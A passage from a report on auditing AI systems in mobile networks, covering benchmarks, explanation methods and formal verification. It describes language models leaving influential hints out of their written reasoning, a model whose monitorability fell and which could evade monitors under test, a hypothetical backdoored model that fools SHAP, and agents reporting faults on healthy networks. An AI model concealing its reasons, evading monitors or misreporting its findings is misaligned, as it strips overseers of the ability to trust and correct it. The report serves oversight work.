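The 99% is an average over cases, like the calibration figures, so the limit could fail far more often in one valley than elsewhere. With 960,000 forecasts a day, a 1% failure rate means about 9,600 limits would be too low each day. An operator that wanted a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would need at least 99,999 past cases, and ideally many more.

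The guarantee assumes only that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. On the night of the motorway closure, the hillside cell had 14 active phones against a limit of 8. None of the 999 old cases came from a night with the motorway closed, so the assumption was false and the guarantee did not apply.

### Drift

Drift is a common form of the same problem. As Stadelmann and colleagues explain, developers measure a model's accuracy on data held back from training and then assume that future data will be similar. They have no theory for predicting that accuracy in advance. When future data differ, the model still returns an answer, with no sign that the case is unfamiliar.

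How soon the operator can detect drift depends on its cause. If a new housing estate pushes traffic beyond anything in the training data, comparing recent inputs with old ones reveals the change within days. But if a bus company moves its last departure from eleven to midnight, the inputs at eleven look the same but no longer predict a quiet hour, so the operator can detect the change only after seeing the traffic that follows.

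Detecting a change at a single cell can take a long time. Suppose the cell's error rate rises from 5% to 7%. Even if the operator could measure all 96 outcomes a day and they were independent, it would need about ten days to distinguish the rise from chance. The rise would not be visible on a dashboard that shows the average of 10,000 cells.

Adaptive forms of conformal prediction widen the margin after each miss and narrow it again after a run of successes. Over a long period, they can keep the average failure rate near its target even while conditions drift. But the wider margin comes too late for any caller affected by the miss that triggered it.

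### How reliable language-model agents are

Language-model agents are easier to assess statistically, because they still fail often enough for a few hundred tasks to show it. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Huawei researchers, gave agents 126 faults to diagnose and 108 forwarding paths to reconstruct, all based on real maintenance cases. The agents typed diagnostic commands and received recorded replies from several manufacturers' equipment. Five human experts did the same tasks, with each task assigned to one expert.

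| | Root causes correct | Paths correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 81% | 96% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 48% | 88% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 32% |
| HermesAgent with Qwen3.7-Max | 25% | 41% |
| HermesAgent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17% | 27% |

The best agent comes close to the experts at tracing paths but falls far short of them at finding causes. Limited access explains some of the gap. In 19 tasks, the decisive command was unavailable and agents had to infer the fault indirectly. GPT-5.5 solved 37% of these, and 74% once the researchers provided direct evidence. The scoring was also strict. When the fault was an interface that someone had shut down, each task had about two such interfaces, and an answer had to name every one. No agent got more than 11% of these tasks right, although this sounds like the easiest fault to find. Each agent tried each task only once, and newer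 models such as GPT-6 Astra may do better.

An auditor should worry more about how the agents reached their correct answers. In 47 of its 60 correct diagnoses, GPT-5.5 skipped at least one check that the experts considered necessary. Yan and colleagues gave credit only for the experts' own commands, so some agents may have found adequate evidence another way. Still, a correct diagnosis without adequate evidence is weak grounds for letting an agent change a live network.

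*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) reports far better results on small emulated networks of 4 to 32 devices. Three agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5, averaged 0.93 out of 1 when a trouble ticket accurately described a real fault. Another language model graded the agents and could give partial credit, so this score and the 48% from CTBench do not measure the same thing. A network operator can therefore learn very little about an agent from a single accuracy figure quoted by its vendor.

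Tseng and colleagues also included tickets about healthy networks, which earlier tests had left out. The agents usually disproved the reported symptom, then kept looking until they found a harmless oddity to blame. They reported a fault in 11% to 24% of the runs that produced an answer. When the ticket was vague and named no device or address, the share rose to 47% on average, and to 74% for Claude Code.

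False alarms at this rate would overwhelm a control room. If 100 of 1,000 tickets concern real faults, an agent that finds all 100 but also reports a fault in 11% of the 900 tickets from healthy networks would make 99 false diagnoses. About half of the repairs it proposed would be to equipment that works.

Configuration is even harder to assess because many different sets of commands can be correct. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore let agents configure emulated routers and tested how the network behaved. Across 3,840 runs, agents using the strongest models solved many tasks, but their performance varied by setting. Agents using weaker models could often produce the commands but departed from the specification or gave up after an unexpected reply. In *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026), four agents managed basic configuration but lost coherence on expert-level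 tasks.

### The industry's own benchmarks

The GSMA, the mobile network operators' trade association, launched the second version of its Open-Telco benchmarks in October 2025. TeleYAML, one of these benchmarks, tests whether a model can turn a plain-language request into a valid configuration file. The best models scored under 30, according to Powell in *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI*. A version of Google's Gemma that AT&T had trained further came first on TeleLogs, which tests fault diagnosis from 5G data. AT&T's chief data officer, Andy Markus, said in ETSI's *The AI Telco Troubleshooting Challenge Launches to Transform Network Reliability* that a model with just 4 billion parameters had beaten GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 on TeleLogs.

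Small samples make model rankings less certain. The *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset* for January 2026 gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a score of 38 on 100 TeleLogs cases, with a standard error of 4.9. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 28 to 48, so a model that scores 45 might be no better.

Powell's *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live* reports that by July 2026 OTel 2.0, which is built on Gemma 4, led the overall leaderboard and that the top three models were all adapted to telecoms, but it gives no scores. AT&T trained the model partly on documents from 3GPP and other standards bodies, and some of the benchmarks draw their questions from such documents. Knowing the standards is useful, but a high score on those questions is not evidence that a model can repair a network.

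### Success on every attempt

Most of these scores come from one attempt at each task. An agent's results can vary between runs, so a network operator also needs to know how consistently it succeeds. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) measures this with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs. If the runs were independent, pass^k would equal the single-run success rate raised to the power k, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would have only a 12% chance of succeeding in 20 runs in a row.

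Real agents' results differ greatly from what we would expect if runs were independent and tasks equally hard. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results from 20 runs of each of 507 business tasks, none of them about networks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of single runs. Under those assumptions, its chance of 20 successes in a row would be about 1 in 50,000. The estimate from the data was 47%, close behind Claude Opus 5 at 48%. Astra evidently does about half of the tasks nearly every time and repeatedly fails at many of the others. Kimi K3 was far more erratic. It solved 94% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was 18%.

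An operator can work with Astra's pattern because testing shows which jobs to withhold from it. With an agent like Kimi K3, success on a job today does not reliably predict success tomorrow.

Network agents show some of the same instability. In FaulT-Bench, 8% of the results for a given agent and scenario changed by at least half of the full scale between repetitions. For *TelcoAgent-Bench*, Bariah, Mefgouda and colleagues (2026) generated 30 variants of each of 49 troubleshooting scenarios by changing details such as load and error rates. The models they tested broadly understood the problems but struggled to follow the required steps consistently across variants. Some of this inconsistency may be fixable. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)* (2026) reports more accurate and consistent diagnoses on TeleLogs when the model has to reason through a fixed structure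 tied to network evidence.

An agent's reliability also depends on the interface it uses to reach the network. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the same task through two interfaces. The agent failed all six attempts with a raw command line, where it could type anything, and succeeded in all six with an interface that accepted only well-formed service requests, validated each change and could undo it. If the interface made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur about 3% of the time, so the interface very probably explains the gap.

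However, six successes do not show that the agent is reliable. The exact formula, which replaces 3/n for a sample this small, gives an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate. Bracciale and colleagues also saw no damage to other services on the network in 4 to 20 runs per interface, which they attribute to the network's isolation between customers rather than the agent's caution. The damage rate could still be as high as 14% after 20 runs without damage, or 53% after four. They call their study a pilot and recommend using the rule of three to choose the sample size for larger studies.

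Larger tests can be cheap to run. A run in FaulT-Bench takes about six minutes, and 600 runs cost about $165. At that price, 300 clean runs, enough to bound the failure rate at 1%, would cost around $80, and 300,000 would cost around $80,000. But the runs have to cover different cases, since repeating one case mostly measures reliability on that case. Fifteen senior experts wrote 359 candidate tasks for CTBench, and 234 passed review. A human expert needed 40 to 60 minutes to solve each one. At that rate, solving 300,000 cases once to check the answers would take about 250,000 hours.

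## What do explanations of a model's output tell an auditor?

Tests measure how often a model fails, but an auditor investigating one failed emergency call also needs to know why the model was so confident that night. The auditor can't read the reason from the cell-sleep model's 5,825 parameters. Network researchers mostly use feature attribution, which assigns each input, or feature, a share of a single output. Language models can also write explanations in plain English, but these need separate treatment because the text is not guaranteed to match the computation.

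### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. SHAP, a widely used software method, applies his rule to a model by treating its input features as the players and its output as the winnings.

Take a cut-down cell-sleep model with only two features, the hour and the load trend, meaning whether the cell's traffic has been rising or falling. (The numbers are again illustrative.)

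| Features the model has | Estimate that traffic stays low |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Hour alone | 0.80 |
| Load trend alone | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.96 |

The method adds the features one at a time and records how far each one moves the estimate. If the hour comes first, it raises the estimate by 0.30, and the load trend then raises it by 0.16. If the load trend comes first, it raises the estimate by 0.20, and the hour then raises it by 0.26. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the method averages each feature's contributions across the two. The hour receives (0.30 + 0.26)/2 = 0.28 and the load trend receives (0.20 + 0.16)/2 = 0.18. These sum to 0.46, the difference between 0.50 and 0.96.

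With n features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where v(S) is the estimate when the model has only the features in the set S, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The full cell-sleep model has 24 inputs and therefore about 16.8 million sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. For models built from decision trees, a shortcut gives exact values quickly.

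The hour and the load trend also interact. Separately, they add 0.30 and 0.20 to the estimate. The sum of these would bring it to 1.00, but the two features together bring it only to 0.96. The 0.04 difference reflects information that the features share, and the Shapley rule subtracts half of it from each feature's contribution.

A model that expects two inputs cannot run with one, so SHAP fills in any missing input with values from other past decisions and averages the results. The 0.50 is an average over the past decisions the engineers chose for comparison. If they had chosen only decisions made at 02:15, with the same mix of load trends, the estimate with neither feature would have been 0.80, because the hour would already be fixed. The estimate with the load trend alone would have been 0.96. SHAP would then have attributed 0 to the hour and 0.16 to the load trend. Both sets of numbers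 are correct. The original set explains why the estimate was higher than usual, and the second explains why it was higher than usual for that time of night. An attribution in an audit file is hard to interpret unless the file also names the comparison set.

### What the numbers establish

The 0.28 and 0.18 describe the model. The auditor can see from them that both features raised the estimate and that the hour raised it more. The table they were calculated from also shows that neither feature alone would normally have brought the estimate above the 0.95 threshold.

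Explanations of a model's output describe how the model used its inputs, not the state of the network. On the night of the failed call, the feed of traffic counts had stalled, so the load trend looked flat while traffic was rising. SHAP would still assign 0.18 to the load trend, because the method takes the inputs as given. After drift, it would also keep assigning 0.28 to the hour until someone retrained the model, even if the hour no longer predicted a quiet road.

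These explanations also don't show that the decision was right. SHAP divides an estimate among the input features in the same way whether the estimate is good or badly wrong, and no feature measured whether a driver on the hill would need the cell. Attribution is most useful to an auditor as a list of inputs to check, with the largest contributions first. On this night, an auditor using that list would have checked the load trend second and traced it to a traffic count that was 45 minutes old.

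### How researchers have tested explanations in networks

Researchers who build explanation tools for networks rarely test them on the people who would use them. The survey *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026) finds that explainability is often an add-on, such as a general ranking of features, with no link to operational decisions. An engineer looking at one failing cell needs to know which setting to change, and a ranking averaged over the whole network may not help.

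*Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* (Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct human ratings. The researchers' model predicts the error rate of a lightpath, a route for light through an optical network, before the network operator sets it up. It uses 12 features, including the number of spans (stretches of fibre) in the route. The researchers picked 40 predictions at random, computed SHAP values for each, and had the language model DeepSeek-R1 turn them into prose. They used one prompt that contained only the SHAP values and another that added the interactions between pairs of features and a detailed structure for the answer.

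Two senior researchers in explainable AI for optical networks rated the texts without knowing which prompt had produced them.

| | SHAP values only | With interactions and structure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Covers the most important points | 88.8% | 95.0% |
| Usefulness, out of 5 | 3.77 | 4.38 |

With 80 ratings per version, the difference in correctness is a single rating. The gain in usefulness is larger, but the second prompt changed two things at once, so the experiment cannot show that the interactions caused the gain. The raters judged correctness by whether the text matched the SHAP output, not by whether the model was right about the lightpath. No working network engineer took part, and nobody measured whether the texts led to better decisions.

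Two texts in the appendix draw opposite conclusions from the same SHAP value, which supports neither. For one lightpath, the number of spans had a SHAP value of −0.0033, meaning that it lowered the predicted error rate. One text concluded that more spans reduce errors, while the other concluded that fewer spans do and recommended going below the current six. The second conclusion makes more physical sense, but the SHAP value compares this route with the average prediction and does not predict what would happen if an engineer changed the route.

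In a follow-up study, *Human-Grounded Evaluation of Large Language Models for Optical Network Automation* (Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026), four experts rated 40 such texts. A small language model, chosen because its ratings agreed best with the experts', then scored 100 texts from each candidate model. Nearly all the candidates came close to full marks for correctness. However, the scoring model's agreement with the experts on correctness is weak evidence that it can spot errors. If the experts approved 97% of the texts, as in the first study, a model that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time.

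Other work measures only speed. Lisboa, Bruno and Both (2026), in *TriSLA*, built a system that decides whether a network can support a new slice, a virtual network with its own promised performance. A random forest, which combines the votes of 320 decision trees, makes the prediction from 19 features. On an emulated network it was 98.68% accurate. In a trial of 240 requests, the system admitted 123 directly, renegotiated 5 and rejected 112, and all 123 kept their promised performance. (By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.4%.)

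The system computed the SHAP values in the background, in about 119 milliseconds, after it had replied to the customer. The explanation can therefore go into an audit file but cannot affect the reply. Lisboa and colleagues also do not report checking whether the explanations were accurate. They could have compared the features SHAP identified with the known cause of the trouble, because they had deliberately overloaded the radio, transport or core part of the network.

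SHAP works less well with reinforcement learning. In *EXPLORA*, Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues (2023) studied agents that divide a base station's radio capacity among three slices and choose how to schedule each slice's users. The team ran 40 half-hour experiments on a radio emulator, with base stations placed as in Rome. Before network measurements reach the agent, another neural network compresses them into a few numbers with no obvious meaning. SHAP could identify which compressed number mattered most to the agent's choice but could not trace it back to, say, a growing queue of data. It also took 26 hours in experiments with four or more users.

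The alternative took 2.3 seconds on average. EXPLORA records each action the agent takes and the network measurements that follow, then summarises the pattern in a small decision tree. The researchers were surprised to find that the agent tended to reduce throughput when it kept its scheduling method and changed only the capacity shares. EXPLORA can also replace an action with one that has worked better before, which raised the median bitrate by 4%. This improvement shows that the record is useful for control, but the record can't tell an auditor why the agent chose its original action, because it covers only the action and what followed.

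Fiandrino and colleagues call EXPLORA's explanations intuitive, but they did not test them with engineers. Two years later, Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues (2025), a team that included Fiandrino, found EXPLORA's output too numerical to be easily understood. In *SymbXRL*, they replaced the numbers with logical statements, such as a large increase in users, and cut the number of possible actions to represent from 31,752 to 180. This may well be an improvement, but they judged the clarity of the result themselves, again without asking a network engineer to use it.

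*Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) draws on two expert studies of software that classifies network traffic. In both, explanations needed context and expert interpretation, and served mainly as a common language between the model's developers and network analysts. None of these measurements can show whether explanations help supervisors catch mistakes or make them trust the model too readily, because that depends on how people respond to them.

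### Can an auditor trust an attribution?

Different explanation methods can give different results for the same decision. Suppose the cell-sleep model receives traffic counts from two meters that always agree. It returns 0.50 with neither count and 0.90 with either or both. Shapley values assign 0.20 to each meter. A simpler method, which removes one feature at a time and measures the change in output, assigns zero to each because the model still returns 0.90 with the other meter's count. An auditor who used the simpler method might conclude that traffic played no part in the decision.

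Defenders of attribution can fairly reply that the two methods answer different questions, one about how to divide the credit and the other about whether the estimate would have changed without this meter. An auditor usually cares more about the second kind of question and can often answer it directly. Replaying the hillside decision with the true traffic count brought the estimate below the threshold, which established more than any division of credit could. However, an auditor can do this only if the correct value is available.

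A dishonest supplier can also manipulate an attribution. SHAP replaces some of a decision's inputs with values from other decisions, which creates combinations that never occur in the network, such as rush-hour traffic at 2:15 a.m. The supplier could build a model that detects these combinations. The model would follow a hidden rule on real inputs, perhaps switching off cells in areas with few high-paying customers, but would use only the hour and the load trend on artificial ones. The attribution would look harmless because SHAP relies on the model's responses to those artificial inputs.

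This takes deliberate fraud. An auditor can look for it by taking real inputs, changing only the suspect feature to another realistic value, and comparing the estimates. A more ordinary risk is that the supplier chooses a flattering comparison set, which takes no fraud, so the auditor should run the attribution independently instead of relying on the supplier's.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes a more basic objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). If a simple explanation matched a model in every case, the network operator could use it instead of the model. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the user may not know which. Rudin also disputes the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised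 features.

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches its model, and it can be very low. Fiandrino and colleagues trained decision trees to imitate their agents, but the trees predicted the agents' actions in only 19% to 59% of cases, depending on the setting, which makes them too inaccurate to explain the agents' behavior.

This criticism does not apply to Shapley values, because they are exact measures of what they define if the software computes them in full. But they leave out most of the model's behaviour. If the estimate were 0.78 with the hour alone and 0.68 with the load trend alone, the attributions would still be 0.28 and 0.18, even though the model would give different estimates whenever one input was missing.

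Rudin's advice seems right for the cell-sleep function. A readable version might let a cell sleep only between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., if it has had fewer than three active phones for an hour, its neighbours are below 40% load and the traffic count is less than five minutes old. An auditor can see at once that this rule has no condition for a closed motorway. Fiandrino and colleagues note that decision trees work well for slower settings of this sort, and AT&T developed a system based on them to configure its base stations. Lisboa and colleagues found that three tree-based models were 98.7% to 99.5% accurate, compared with 92.8% and 71.8% for two neural networks. But this comparison only partly supports Rudin, because nobody can read 320 trees at once and the study did not test one small tree on its own.

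The case is weaker for fast radio control. The failure of the imitation trees suggests that those agents' behaviour is hard to describe simply, although a readable controller designed from scratch might do better than the trees did. Language-model agents have no readable substitute with comparable abilities. Researchers can examine the internal features of such a model, but most network operators will have only the text it produces.

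A readable model can also be wrong. Without the condition on the age of the count, the rule above would have put the hillside cell to sleep on the same stale data, although the omission would have been easier to notice beforehand.

### The written reasoning of language models

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A network agent might write a page about alarms and link states before deciding to restart a router. This text reads like an explanation, and an auditor can follow it without the training needed to read a SHAP plot. But the model generates it in the same way as any other text, and a factor can influence the answer without appearing in the chain of thought.

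In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions and added a hint towards one answer, such as a remark about what the user believes. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so an auditor should not assume that a longer explanation discloses more.

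Young repeated the exercise on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. When the hint was a suggestion from the user, the models disclosed it in 53.9% of cases on average. These percentages also depend on what counts as disclosure. Three ways of deciding this gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

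A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Keywords are a crude measure, but a gap this wide suggests that an auditor whose log contains only the final answers would miss many of the acknowledgements.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar problems with ordinary prompts, which are less artificial than exam questions with planted hints. Models sometimes gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified it with different arguments each time. Models trained to reason at length did better, but their explanations were still not entirely faithful.

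Written reasoning can be incomplete and still help a monitor, a person or program that reads it for signs of trouble. A model may have to work out in text how to disable an alarm, even if that text omits other influences on its output. Researchers call this usefulness monitorability. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company reported in the model card a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

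OpenAI states that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but bases this largely on tests that instructed the model to evade them. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and reports that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A network operator should retest any monitor that was tested on an earlier model, but should not conclude that Astra conceals its reasons in everyday fault-finding.

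The trend may continue for technical reasons. Astra is a looped Transformer, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company behind Astra to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

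### An agent's reasons in an incident file

Suppose an agent restarts cell 12 during a fault, cutting off calls. In its reasoning, the agent cites a temperature alarm but doesn't mention a technician's remark in the trouble ticket, "probably cell 12 again". In the hint tests, models left similar planted suggestions out of their reasoning nearly half the time.

An auditor can check parts of the stated reason against the log of tool calls, which shows whether the alarm existed and whether the agent read it before acting. This check is worth making even when the diagnosis was correct, because GPT-5.5 often reached correct diagnoses in CTBench without the evidence that experts expected.

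The auditor needs an experiment to find out whether the alarm caused the restart. The auditor reruns the agent many times on the recorded inputs, then repeats the runs with the alarm removed.

| Inputs (illustrative) | Runs that restart cell 12 |
|---|---|
| Complete record | 19 of 20 |
| Without the temperature alarm | 18 of 20 |
| Without the technician's remark | 4 of 20 |

On these numbers, the decision depended mainly on the remark and very little on the alarm, regardless of the explanation in the reasoning text. Like any replay of an agent, the method needs a complete record. It also needs the same model version, which the supplier may have withdrawn by the time of the audit if the operator rents the model.

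The agent's stated reason still belongs in the file as a claim to test. The file should include the full reasoning text where the supplier makes it available, since a summary may leave out the only mention of what mattered. It should also record when the agent gave the reason. If an investigator asks the agent the next morning why it restarted the cell, the model will generate a new answer from whatever logs are in its prompt. That answer may be a sensible reading of the logs, but it is not a record of what happened during the night.

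## What can be checked inside the model itself?

The auditor had to change the agent's inputs and count the restarts to find out why it restarted cell 12. An auditor with access to the model's parameters can also examine its computation. Researchers have tried two ways to do this for network functions. Formal verification proves that a small neural network has a stated property for every input in a chosen range. Mechanistic auditing searches a language model's internal activity for signs that the model follows the intended rule.

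### Proving a property for every input

A test covers only the inputs that someone tries. Formal verification calculates with whole ranges of inputs instead.

As an illustration, suppose a single neuron computes y = max(0, 2a − b), where a is a cell's recent traffic and b is how fast that traffic is falling, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The cell stays on if y is at least 0.4. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the smallest possible value of 2a − b is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both are positive, so the max(0, …) changes nothing and y lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The cell stays on for every input in this region, including those nobody has tested. If the threshold were 0.6, this claim would be false, because a = 0.4 and b = 0.3 give y = 0.5.

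With more neurons, the calculated ranges become wider than the true ones. Suppose a second neuron computes w = max(0, a + b), which lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the next layer computes y − w. Subtracting one range from the other gives −0.4 to 0.6. But y is smallest when a is 0.4 and w is largest when a is 0.6, and a cannot be both at once. In this region y − w equals a − 2b, which runs from −0.2 to 0.4. The wider range is still valid because it contains every possible output, but it may be too wide to prove what the engineers need.

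The usual remedy is to split the region and calculate a range for each part. Halving the ranges of both a and b gives four smaller regions, and combining their results gives a range of −0.3 to 0.5, narrower than the original −0.4 to 0.6. A verification tool keeps splitting until it has proved the property everywhere, found a counterexample or run out of time.

The tool often runs out of time. If the input to a max(0, …) neuron can be positive or negative within the region, the tool may have to consider both cases, and n such neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations. For the 128 hidden neurons of the cell-sleep model, that is about 3 × 10³⁸. Real problems rarely involve that many, because the inputs to most neurons stay on one side of zero in a small region.

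For the cell-sleep model, engineers might try to prove that adding active phones never raises the estimate of a quiet period, or that the estimate stays below 0.95 whenever neighbouring cells are more than 80% full. They can state both properties without knowing the correct estimate for any cell. But a proof covers only how the model calculates the estimate from its inputs. A model with the first property could still have put the hillside cell to sleep because the traffic count was stale. A proof about the estimate also can't show that an emergency caller will get through.

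### What researchers proved and refuted in 2021

In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021), Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues applied formal verification to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. One of these controllers, Aurora, handles congestion control by deciding how fast a computer sends data. Sending too fast causes the network to drop packets, and sending too slowly wastes capacity.

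Some requirements concern behaviour over time, so the researchers linked several copies of the neural network in a row. Each copy received inputs that could follow from the previous copy's decision. The researchers then searched for a sequence of decisions that broke the requirement.

| Requirement for Aurora | Result |
|---|---|
| On a clear network, do not keep the same rate forever | No counterexample in up to 10 steps |
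| On a clear network, eventually raise the rate | Refuted |
| When at least half of the packets are lost, lower the rate | Refuted |
| When such losses continue, eventually lower the rate | No counterexample in up to 8 steps |

In one counterexample, Aurora kept lowering its sending rate on a clear network until it reached the minimum, and stayed there. Someone testing by hand would probably not look for this fault, because a controller that has learned to avoid losses seems most trustworthy when there are none.

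The positive results don't prove that a requirement always holds, because a longer sequence might still break it. Searching longer sequences also takes much more time. For the last requirement, the search took seconds for up to 3 steps and hours for 7 or 8, and at 9 steps the tool had not finished after 24 hours.

The same team checked DeepRM, which allocates processors and memory to jobs in a computing cluster. They showed that it violates three of four requirements, with a single decision as the counterexample for each. In two of these counterexamples, the scheduler tried to start a job when all the processors and memory were in use, instead of waiting. The team proved that DeepRM meets the remaining requirement, although the paper is inconsistent about which one that was.

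These verdicts do not apply directly to the original systems. The tool could not handle Aurora's smooth activation functions, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced them with max(0, …) and retrained the network. DeepRM normally samples its action from a probability distribution, but they trained a deterministic version. They also point out that some such systems already have hand-written rules that override bad decisions.

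A follow-up, *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), used k-induction to remove the limit on the number of steps for some properties. The tool shows that a property holds for the first k steps, and that whenever it holds for k steps in a row, it also holds for the next. The property therefore holds for a sequence of any length.

### How large a network is now within reach

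Network controllers are unusually well suited to verification because they are small. Engineers give them a few meaningful measurements, such as delay and packet loss, so they need fewer layers than a model that processes raw images.

Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, verified a controller called CMARS, which decides how many units of radio capacity each network slice gets. It has 19 inputs and, judging by its layer sizes, about 2,200 to 3,700 parameters. They compared two copies of the controller on slightly different inputs. One property they checked was that a slice whose signal gets worse should not lose much capacity. Another was that a tiny change in the measurements should not cause a large change in the allocation.

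The second property failed in one version. In a lightly loaded network, changing the inputs by no more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 moved the allocation from 3 of the 30 units to 29. Ordinary measurement noise could be larger than that. The researchers think such cases were rare in the training data, and a test based on typical traffic would probably miss them.

The properties were also lenient, since a change violated them only if it reached about half of the available units. A controller that changed an allocation by a third of the units would have passed. So would one that always gave every slice 10 units, which would be stable but useless. The properties are therefore worth proving only for a controller that already performs well.

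For the versions of CMARS with two hidden layers, one of the three tools settled each question within ten minutes. With three hidden layers, it ran out of time on some. The team also tried to verify two versions of a video-streaming controller, with 27,142 and 103,174 parameters. Both earned nearly the same reward in training, but the smaller one left about 45% fewer questions unresolved. An operator that plans to verify a model therefore has a good reason to train the smallest one that performs well enough. The cell-sleep model has 5,825 parameters, so it can probably be verified, at least for limited ranges of inputs.

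An auditor who receives a certificate marked "verified" should first ask for those ranges. When Zangooei and colleagues let each of Aurora's nine inputs vary over 70% of its range, all three tools proved all three properties. Over the full range, one tool refuted all three properties and the other two ran out of time. With nine inputs, a region covering 70% of each range contains only 0.7⁹, or 4%, of the full volume. The excluded part may also include ordinary conditions. On an uncongested network, for example, delay is close to its minimum, at the edge of its range, so the proof may well not have covered it.

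The annual competition for verification tools includes much larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes 25 sets of problems, with networks ranging from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The tools did not necessarily solve every problem at those sizes. The largest network classifies images, and some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. A proof about one pixel in one photograph gives little information about how the network behaves on other inputs.

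The competition also shows how far language models are from being verifiable. Two of its entries were vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. Because transformers are hard to verify, their designers limited them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is about 8,000 times larger. Another entry used a network with only 4,000 parameters to classify sentences that a language model had already turned into numbers, and the proof did not cover the language model.

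### Can an auditor trust a proof?

An auditor can check a counterexample by running the model on it, but a "safe" verdict is harder to check because it depends on a complicated tool that may have bugs. In the competition's main track, under the stricter scoring, three of the seven tools returned 62 results between them that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool produced 55 of these, and according to its own description, its "safe" verdicts are not guaranteed. Kaulen and colleagues have a longer-term goal of requiring tools to supply proofs of such verdicts, which others could check. Until then, an auditor can at least run a second tool to see whether it gives the same verdict.

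Rounding causes problems here as well as in replays. The organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, because the two machines rounded differently. An auditor should therefore test a counterexample on the hardware that the network operator uses.

A proof about a model does not carry over to a retrained version. Zangooei and colleagues saw some properties hold at one stage of training and fail at a later one. Retraining is less of a problem for proofs than for long tests. The largest set of questions about CMARS had 210 items, each with a ten-minute limit, so one tool working through them in sequence would need at most 35 hours. The operator could repeat the proofs for every new version. *Canopy* (2024) makes verification part of training by combining certificates for a congestion controller with the reward the controller learns from.

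### The A3 condition

A network operator might be able to learn which rule a language model relies on, even though it cannot prove much about the model. *Can We Trust AI in 6G?* (Jiang, Huang and Wang, 2026) proposes mechanistic auditing to find that rule in language models that make or support network decisions. The paper starts from the fact that two models can pass the same tests even if one follows the rule in the specification and the other uses a shortcut that happened to work in its training data. The shortcut may stop working when conditions change.

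The main example is event A3, a condition in the 3GPP specifications for handing a phone over from one cell to another. The condition holds when the neighbouring cell's signal, after certain corrections, exceeds the serving cell's by more than a required margin. The margin is the sum of two settings, a hysteresis and an event offset, and it keeps small fluctuations in the signal from triggering handovers. Suppose the hysteresis is 1 decibel (dB), the event offset is 3 dB and the corrections are zero. The neighbour's signal must then be more than 4 dB stronger. Signal strength is measured in dBm, where a number closer to zero means a stronger signal.

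| Serving cell | Neighbour | Difference | Does A3 hold? | Is the neighbour stronger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 dBm | −95 dBm | 5 dB | Yes | Yes |
| −100 dBm | −97 dBm | 3 dB | No | Yes |
| −100 dBm | −103 dBm | −3 dB | No | No |

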